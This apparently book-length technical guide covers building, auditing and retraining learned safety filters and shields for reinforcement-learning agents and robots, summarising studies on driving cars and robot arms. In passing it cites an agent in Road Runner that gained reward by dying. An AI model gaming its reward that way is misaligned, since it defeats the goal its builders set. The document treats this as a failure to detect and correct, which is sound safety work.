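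### A filter that reacts to wrong predictions

A module with a world model predicts what the camera will show next, so the program can compare each prediction with the image that follows. A poor match is a warning that an ordinary classifier can't provide. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) uses this comparison to make a safety filter more cautious when its predictions are poor.

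At each step, the program measures the distance between the predicted state and the state it infers from the new image, both in the world model's compressed representation. From the errors so far it calculates a radius q. The filter then replaces the safety value of the next predicted state, ẑ, with

the lowest V(z) among all states z within distance q of ẑ.

If this value is at or below the threshold, the fallback policy takes over. The filter behaves almost normally when predictions are accurate, because q is small, but q grows as predictions get worse, and the filter then accounts for worse outcomes.

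The filter continuously adjusts the radius, q. In the experiments, it was set to use a radius that 20% of errors would exceed, so it started from the 80th percentile of past errors. An error larger than q raises the percentile by four points, to the 84th. Each error within q lowers it by one point, so four accurate predictions offset one large error. An upper limit on q keeps the search close to the predicted state. Raising that limit guards against larger errors but can make the filter too cautious. The filter sets q to the upper limit at the start, when it has few past errors to use.

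In one simulation, a car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Three other filters let it collide with an obstacle. One of them relied on disagreement among several predictions, but the predictions agreed with one another and were all wrong. The adaptive filter detected the larger prediction errors and steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal also tested a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded successful and failed movements in 480 runs across four filters and three conditions. When the filters received delayed images, the adaptive filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. Its extra calculation increased the time per step from 17 to 18 milliseconds to about 40, which was still fast enough for a robot that made 15 decisions a second.

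In a simulated task, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When Cao and Bansal changed the timing of the predictions or delayed the images, the adaptive filter had the highest success rate, but its greater caution left more attempts unfinished than before. Another filter had even fewer failures but often stalled the robot.

The method reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, and Cao and Bansal say it provides no formal safety guarantee. They tested it on fixed policies and replayed movements, not on an agent that was still learning. The method would probably help when a learning agent reaches places that the world model predicts badly. It might not help with a failure like the one in Road Runner, because a world model can predict the next image perfectly while the safety value attached to that image is wrong.

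### Two reasons for a falling takeover rate

The takeover rate falls when the agent gets safer, but it also falls when the safety network misses more dangers, so builders can't tell from this rate alone whether the agent is getting safer. Suppose 2% of frames are unsafe at the start, and the network misses 5% of the unsafe frames and raises false alarms on 1% of the safe ones. The table compares this starting point with two invented later stages, per 100,000 frames.

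| | Unsafe frames | Frames with an alarm | Unsafe frames passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000 | 2,880 | 100 |
| Safer agent, same miss rate | 500 | 1,470 | 25 |
| Same agent, 75% of dangers missed | 2,000 | 1,480 | 1,500 |

Someone who saw only the takeover rate could not distinguish the two later stages, because the number of alarms roughly halves in both. In one, the agent has become four times safer, while in the other, 15 times as many dangers get through as at the start.

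A network can become blinder in this sense without any change to its weights, as in the example of the cut bends. It can also forget if it trains continuously alongside the agent. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* that as a walking robot improves, falls become rare in its recent data. A network that trains mainly on recent data can then lose the ability to recognise earlier kinds of failure. Builders therefore need to check the module in several ways while the agent learns.

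### Logging takeovers and accidents separately

The builder should count accidents with a method that doesn't depend on the safety network, such as a collision sensor or the sudden changes in speed that Hilleli and El-Yaniv used. If the count relied on the network, it would leave out accidents caused by dangers the network failed to detect.

For each accident, the log should show whether there was an alarm, how long before the impact it came, and which policy was in control. This points to the part that needs work:

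- If there was no alarm, the network missed the danger or the threshold was too lax.
- If the alarm came too late for the fallback policy to act, the unsafe labels need to begin earlier.
- If the alarm came in time but the fallback policy still crashed, the fallback policy needs improvement.
- If the agent crashed just after regaining control, the exit threshold was probably too low.

Plotting accidents and reward on the same time axis also helps. The late failure in Road Runner would have stood out on such a plot, because the agent was gaining reward by dying. The plot has to cover the whole of training, since a lack of accidents early on is only weak evidence that a more skilled agent will avoid them.

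### Auditing the frames the network passed

Takeovers are easy to notice, but missed dangers are among the frames the module passed, and many don't end in an accident, so somebody has to look for them. In the invented example above, a random sample of 1,000 passed frames would contain about 15 dangers if the network had become worse at recognising danger, and most likely none if the agent had become safer. The sample should come from many runs because neighbouring frames are so alike.

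Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran an audit of this kind on simulated robots in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. They recorded whether a learned safety score classed each executed action as safe, then checked whether a violation followed later in the episode. In three tasks, the score classed 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation as safe, and it flagged 22% to 32% of the steps that no violation followed. No violations occurred in two other tasks, so there were no missed dangers to count.

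Hindsight labels like these are easy to produce, but they somewhat exaggerate the network's errors, because a safe action can precede a violation that a later mistake caused. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their figures reflect the policy's later actions as well as the safety score. A person can separate the two by reviewing the frames, at least for a sample.

Random samples often miss very rare dangers. At Road Runner's final rate of one death per 10,000 frames, a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The builder can add frames from the seconds before each accident and frames that look unlike anything in the training data. The *CriticHack* results suggest also adding frames the module passed in episodes with unusually high reward, because further training is likely to make any dangers in them more common. Luo and colleagues could predict which mistakes would become more common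 using only the untrained policy's attempts, so this part of the audit can start before the agent has learned anything.

### Relabelling and retraining

Once the audit finds dangers that the network passed, an instructor should label them, along with similar safe frames, and retrain the network. Saunders and colleagues suggest repeating the human-supervised phase whenever the agent's behaviour starts to shift. An outdated network can be worse than none. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), a filter that learned once from recorded data raised the average number of unsafe steps from 179 to 196 in one task and from 167 to 186 in another. A version that kept adapting to the current policy modestly reduced the original averages, to 170 and 160.

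New examples should be added to the old ones instead of replacing them. Ju and colleagues keep safe and unsafe examples in separate stores and draw a fixed share of every training batch from each, so old failures stay in the training data even when the robot rarely falls. In FAITH, Zhang and colleagues use one large replay memory for the same purpose, and retain cases close to the safety boundary as well as actual violations.

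Before deploying the new network, the builder can test it on a permanent collection of every danger found so far. If it misses a danger that the old version caught, retraining has introduced a new weakness. The builder also has to set the threshold again, since any calibration guarantee applied only to the old network and the agent's old behaviour. It's safer to pause the agent's learning during this work, so that the agent doesn't change while the builder is measuring it.

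### Testing with the module off

The takeover rate and the accident count measure the agent and the module together. To find out what the agent has learned, the builder has to let it act without the module. On a real machine this could cause the accidents the module is there to prevent, so the test should be run in a simulator.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots to cross a shared space with a filter that corrected unsafe actions. When they removed the filter from an agent trained with a standard algorithm, collisions occurred in 98% of episodes. They give two reasons. The filter turned many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so the agent overrated the unsafe ones. It also kept near-collisions out of the training data, so the agent had no practice at getting out of them.

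Their own method trains the agent only on the actions the robots executed. It also has the agent imitate the filter's corrections in artificial situations where a collision is close. These agents had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes with the filter removed and only nearby objects as input. Kuutti and colleagues' highway agents, trained with a penalty for each breach, also stayed safe without their braking rules. Whether an agent comes to rely on its module therefore seems to depend largely on how the program trains it.

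An agent that fails this test can still be useful if the module will always stay on. But it hasn't learned to drive safely without the module, so almost any danger the network misses may cause an accident. The network therefore needs a much lower miss rate for such an agent than for one that drives safely alone.

The same test can measure the safety network if it keeps scoring every frame without being able to intervene. During normal training, a takeover hides what would have happened otherwise, so nobody can tell a successful rescue from a false alarm. With takeovers disabled, the builder can check whether an accident follows each alarm and whether an alarm came before each accident. This gives the rates of false alarms and missed dangers for the agent's current behaviour, although only for images from the simulator. Repeating the test at regular intervals on a frozen copy of the agent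 shows whether a falling takeover rate comes from better driving or from a growing number of missed dangers.

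## What has to be rebuilt for a new task

Hilleli and El-Yaniv acknowledge that the way they built their safety module depended on the particular task. They suggested several techniques that might work for arbitrary tasks but didn't test them. Their module depends on the task in four ways:

- The instructor's labels define what counts as danger.
- The safety network knows what danger looks like only in images similar to its training data.
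- The fallback policy works only in situations it has learned to handle.
- The threshold suits one mix of situations and one balance between missed dangers and false alarms.

A new task may change only one or two of these, so a builder can often keep part of the module.

### Five changes to the steering car

The original experiment already gave the agent a new goal, staying in one lane, while the fallback policy came from a driver who ignored the lanes. The module still reduced accidents, because leaving the road is dangerous whichever lane the agent is meant to follow. Moving the goal to another lane would require new labels for the reward network but not for the safety network. The threshold would still need checking, because a car in the rightmost lane drives beside the edge, where small errors in the safety score cause more false alarms. A racing goal that involves driving along the edge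 would also require a new definition of danger.

Danger can look different on a new track even though its definition stays the same. Hilleli and El-Yaniv expect their implementation to work for any driving game steered from the keyboard. That is plausible for the training procedure, but the trained networks may not transfer. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) describes a system that monitors for conflicts with other road users. When it was moved unchanged from city streets to highways, false triggers rose from 0.34 to 7.5 per minute. This was partly because its lane detector relied on a yellow centre line, which the highway recordings lacked, so it found the lane in only 4.5% of frames. The per-minute figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the system made ten decisions a second on the highway and only two in the city. Per decision, the rate rose from about 0.3% to 1.3%. A safety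 network could learn a similar shortcut, such as treating green at the bottom of the picture as danger, and then miss a gravel verge.

Adding traffic changes what counts as dangerous, so the instructor has to label by a new rule. Under the original rule, a car about to hit the back of a lorry counts as safe because it is still on the road and facing the right way. Collecting more frames under that rule would only make the network more confident that such frames are safe.

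The images may also be too coarse for traffic. Suppose two cars are heading towards each other, each at 50 km/h, and the alarm must come 1.7 seconds before impact, the median time at which people in the dashcam study described earlier said they would act. The cars are then about 47 metres apart. If the camera has a 60-degree field of view, a car 1.8 metres wide takes up only about six of the image's 192 pixel columns. The fallback policy, which was trained on empty roads and can't brake, might also swerve around one car into another.

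Hilleli and El-Yaniv suggest extending the method to control speed. With the same delay and braking as before, a car needs about 57 metres to stop from 100 km/h, compared with 15 metres from 50 km/h. Whether the car can still avoid a crash therefore depends on its speed as well as on what the image shows. The safety network can estimate speed from its two screenshots, but giving it the speed directly would be more reliable. If the agent can accelerate, brake or coast while steering left, right or straight, it has nine actions instead of three. The fallback policy and the agent's Q-network then need new output layers, and the instructor has to record new demonstrations with the pedals.

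Speed control would also affect the program around the module. The original program restarted the game whenever the car stood still, which would now penalise a car that had stopped for good reason. It also treated sudden changes in speed as accidents, so hard braking might be counted as one.

Almost everything has to be rebuilt for a different robot. Hilleli and El-Yaniv note that tasks such as cooking or loading a dishwasher require a policy to operate many controls at once. They call it a major open question whether their approach can train real robots without a realistic simulator. The Pong safety network worked with several agents, but they all played the same game with the same controls.

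### Training on safe behaviour alone

Hilleli and El-Yaniv suggest, among other techniques, single-class classification, in which a network learns only from safe examples and flags anything that looks different. The instructor then doesn't have to demonstrate unsafe behaviour for each new task.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) applied this idea to a self-driving car. A network learned to recreate images from ordinary driving, so a poor recreation suggested an unfamiliar scene. The program smoothed the recreation error over time so that a single odd frame would not cause an alarm. If the smoothed error exceeded a threshold, the program brought the car to a safe state.

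Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared several such detectors on robot arms. One of the better ones uses two networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change. The second, g, learns to reproduce the output of f on successful runs. The score for a new input x is

‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

which tends to be small for familiar inputs and larger for unfamiliar ones. The threshold varies over the course of the task, and its calibration on successful runs limits false alarms.

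Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it passes. The best detector in each test scored an average of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Guessing would score 50%. A builder should expect somewhat less than these averages, because nobody knows in advance which detector will do best.

Their tests also show that a change of setting can call for new thresholds. In simulation, they moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through a run, and the old thresholds still worked well. On the real robots, they crumpled a towel before the robot folded it, or gave the robot a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones. With the old thresholds, some detectors then flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new setting worked better. This approach saves the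 instructor from staging failures, but the builder still has to collect safe runs in each new setting.

Unusual behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that detectors of unusual behaviour tend to flag robot runs as failures too early. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) added a model that interprets images and text to separate harmless oddities from real failures, which raised accuracy by 17.38% on its test set. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, because the agent is supposed to try things the instructor didn't. Such a detector isn't reliable enough to use alone, but it could serve as a second alarm for unfamiliar scenes.

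A detector trained on failures from many tasks may transfer better to new ones. *SAFE* (2025) describes a single detector trained on successful and failed runs of several robot tasks. Its input is the internal features of the robot's own policy, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and a written instruction into movements. The detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 81% of the time on tasks it was trained on and 78% on new tasks, while the two-network detector fell from 75% to 66%. However, the *SAFE* detector predicts whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether it will cause harm, and a robot can knock over a vase and still finish its task. The policy's features would also change as an agent learns, so the detector would need regular retraining.

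### Letting the network abstain

Hilleli and El-Yaniv also suggest selective prediction, in which a network may decline to classify a case. Its performance is measured by its coverage, which is the share of cases it classifies, and its error rate on those cases. Suppose a safety network classifies 10,000 frames from a new track and gets 400 wrong. If it declines to classify the 1,000 frames with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 300 of the errors, its coverage is 90% and its error rate falls from 4% to 1.1%.

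The module still needs a rule for the other 1,000 frames. The fallback policy could drive during them, but the agent would lose a tenth of its practice time. The builder could also have the instructor label these frames and then retrain the network, which takes far less work than labelling every frame.

Abstaining helps only if the network is unsure when it is wrong. In traffic, the old safety network might be very confident that a car heading for a lorry is safe. A measure of how unusual the image is could help. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) uses a world model to produce such a measure, which it uses to adjust the confidence of a separate safety predictor. The researchers trained both on ordinary laps of a small robot car around an indoor track about 20 metres long. They then tested the system in the dark and with blurred images, which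 change what danger looks like, and with a steering bias and added delay, which change how the machine responds. A builder could use the same four tests on any camera-based module.

Their last suggestion is drift detection, which tests whether recent data still resemble the old data. It can show when a module needs rebuilding, but the builder still has to rebuild it.

### Reusing a pretrained vision model

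A vision model already trained on large collections of images might need fewer examples of a new task. Tabbara and colleagues tested five such models, two of them based on DINOv2. They either froze the model and trained only the parts of the filter that use its output, or fine-tuned the model while training the rest of the filter.

The table shows how many steps per run violated the safety requirement, on average, for filters that score each action directly. The DINOv2 rows use the version that summarises the whole image in one short list of numbers.

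| | Humanoid placing an apple in a bowl | Car seen from above | Car with its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.06 |
| Vision network trained from scratch | 2.82 | 5.96 | 36.04 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.28 | 4.96 | 48.62 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.60 | 30.68 |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons, some of which used a vision network without large-scale pretraining. But it can make a filter too cautious. The car with its own camera reached its goal in every run without a filter, in 44% of runs with the frozen DINOv2 filter and in 26% with the fine-tuned one.

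Freezing the pretrained model is risky. In 6 of 15 cases, there were more violations with a filter that used a frozen model than with no filter. Some of these differences were small, and each figure comes from only 50 runs, but a builder can't assume that a good general-purpose vision model will make a good safety filter.

Pretraining didn't remove the need for labels either. Tabbara and colleagues collected 2,000 to 3,000 simulator-labelled runs in each environment, and training the safety values took another one to two days. Their fourth environment, in which a car followed another through a town, is the closest to the steering car in traffic. They tested only failure classifiers there, not complete filters, and found elsewhere that a good classifier doesn't always lead to a good filter.

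### Defining danger with a picture

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change what counts as dangerous without retraining. The user supplies a picture of a situation to avoid, and the system treats similar situations as failures. It builds on the method of learning safety values inside a world model.

The world model compresses the current image into a representation z and the user's picture into c. A small network P, the projector, then extracts the features that matter for danger. The current state counts as a failure if

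similarity(P(z), P(c)) ≥ s,

where the similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and s is a calibrated threshold. The projector is necessary because two pictures can be alike in many ways. If the user shows a car on sunlit grass, the system has to know that the grass matters and the sunlight doesn't.

During training, the program picks random images from its recordings and treats each as a danger. It learns a safety value and a fallback policy that both depend on the chosen image, so a new image changes both.

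In a simulated driving task, the fallback policy kept the car safe from 92.4% of the recoverable starting positions, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed danger. The difference is about four of the 250 starting positions, so the added flexibility seems to have reduced safety little, if at all. Without the projector, the rate fell to 83.6%. The user can also adjust the level of caution without retraining. When Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the threshold for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres.

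AnySafe also tested a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table while keeping them away from a place shown in a picture. The objects came too close less than 2% of the time. In another comparison, the forbidden place lay between two regions that had their own fixed filters. AnySafe recognised the danger, but none of the fixed filters did.

This flexibility is limited because the picture has to resemble something in the world model's training data, and the projector needs detailed labels. For the robot arm, these labels were the positions of the objects in 300 recordings, and the threshold required another 4,000 labelled images. The projector also learned only one kind of similarity, based on position. A user could probably mark a damaged stretch of a familiar track as forbidden for the steering car, but a picture of a lorry wouldn't work if the world model had only seen empty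 roads.

### Writing rules over detected objects

Another approach is to use a network only to find objects and let written rules decide what is safe. For the steering car, a rule might allow an action other than braking only if

d − e > v·t + v²/(2b),

where d is the measured distance to the obstacle, e the largest possible measurement error, v the speed, t the time before a later command can take effect, and b the braking strength. At 50 km/h, with t = 0.17 seconds, b = 7 m/s² and e = 2 metres, the car would have to brake about 18 metres before the obstacle. If the speed changes, the builder only has to put in a new number.

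*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined rules of this kind with an agent that learned from images. To train the detector, the researchers needed only one picture of each dangerous object and one of the background. A program made the training images by pasting the objects into the background at random positions and angles. The researchers verified the rules with a theorem prover. Whenever the agent proposed an unsafe action, the system replaced it with a random safe one.

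The system was tested in four simple two-dimensional environments. An ordinary agent had between 3,733 and 13,983 safety violations in each, while the agent with the rules had none. The agent with the rules earned about as much reward as the ordinary agent in three environments and much more in the fourth, where it had to follow another vehicle. In one environment, hitting an obstacle created more objects to collect for reward, but the rules prevented the agent from exploiting this.

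A new goal requires no change to the detector or the rules, because the agent still learns from the whole image. A new kind of obstacle requires another picture and more training for the detector, and perhaps a new rule. A different machine requires a new model of how it moves and a new proof.

The proof assumes that this model is correct, that the detector's error never exceeds a known limit, and that an agent that has taken only safe actions always has another one available. If the detector misses an object, the guarantee no longer applies. Detection was easy in the test environments because the objects were always the same size and the pasted copies looked exactly like the originals. On a real road, cars look smaller at a distance and block one another from view, and a car boxed in by traffic may have no safe action left.

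### A geometric shield for robot arms

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a shield that uses distances between objects and needs no training examples of danger. The shield supervises a robot arm whose policy is fixed, so the experiments don't involve reinforcement learning.

A depth camera measures the positions of visible surfaces. Image and language models then identify the object the robot should pick up and where it should go. The robot may touch the object, its destination and the surface under the object, and the shield treats everything else as an obstacle. The shield predicts the positions of the gripper and any object it is holding over the next five actions, or a quarter of a second. It allows only the actions before the first one that would bring the gripper or the held object within 6.67 cm of an obstacle. If the first action would come too close, the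 arm moves up and away from the obstacle, and the shield checks again.

Wang and colleagues tested the shield in 900 simulated episodes with a policy that had already trained on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations:

| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed without a violation | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| At least one violation | 52.6% | 6.1% |
| No violation, but task not completed | 22.1% | 68.3% |

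The shield prevented most violations but hardly increased the number of safely completed tasks. Usually the robot avoided the obstacle but then failed to finish the task. A learning agent might eventually find a way around, but a fixed policy can't learn from being blocked. The shield did better in a test on a real robot, where an obstacle stood between a carrot and its destination. The robot completed the task without contact in all 20 trials with the shield and in none without it.

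The shield transferred well to new objects and policies. In tasks with unfamiliar objects held in a human hand, it reduced the share of episodes with violations from 80.7% to 3.3%. It also reduced violations by 62% to 72% for three other policies without being retrained. It would be harder to use on a car, because perception and filtering together took about 0.19 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres in that time. The shield also doesn't predict how obstacles will move, which is essential in traffic.

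Many hazards have nothing to do with distance. The tests came from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with five groups of tasks. Wang and colleagues used the two that involve avoiding obstacles. The others test whether a robot grasps objects by a safe part, moves safely when interacting with people, and recognises dangerous instructions. The shield's distance rule allows contact with the target, so it can't tell whether the robot is holding a knife by the blade. It also can't detect that a cup is tilting, that the gripper is crushing an egg, or that the robot is about to pour bleach into a saucepan. A builder could use geometry to prevent collisions and train a safety network for the remaining hazards.

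### What to redo after each change

Before rebuilding anything, the builder should check which parts still work by running the old safety network on labelled recordings from the new setting and testing the fallback policy separately. If several changes apply, the builder should follow every relevant row.

| Change | Relabel | Retrain | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal, same dangers | Examples for the reward | Reward network and agent | False alarms in the places the new goal requires; threshold |
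| New track, camera or lighting | A sample of new frames, using the old definition of danger | Safety network and fallback policy, if either does poorly | Both kinds of error in the new setting; fallback policy; threshold |
| New kind of danger, such as traffic | New examples, and any old frames the new definition affects | Safety network and usually the fallback policy | Each kind of danger separately, including the old ones; warning time; threshold |
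| New speeds or controls | Frames whose safety depends on speed; new demonstrations | Safety network, fallback policy and agent | Stopping distance; accident counter; restart rule; threshold |
| New fallback policy | States that only one of the two policies can recover from | Safety network, if those labels change | Recovery from many starting positions; entry and exit thresholds |
| New agent, same task and machine | Nothing at first | Agent | Missed dangers throughout training |
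| New robot | All examples | All networks | The whole module, first in a simulator or at low speed |
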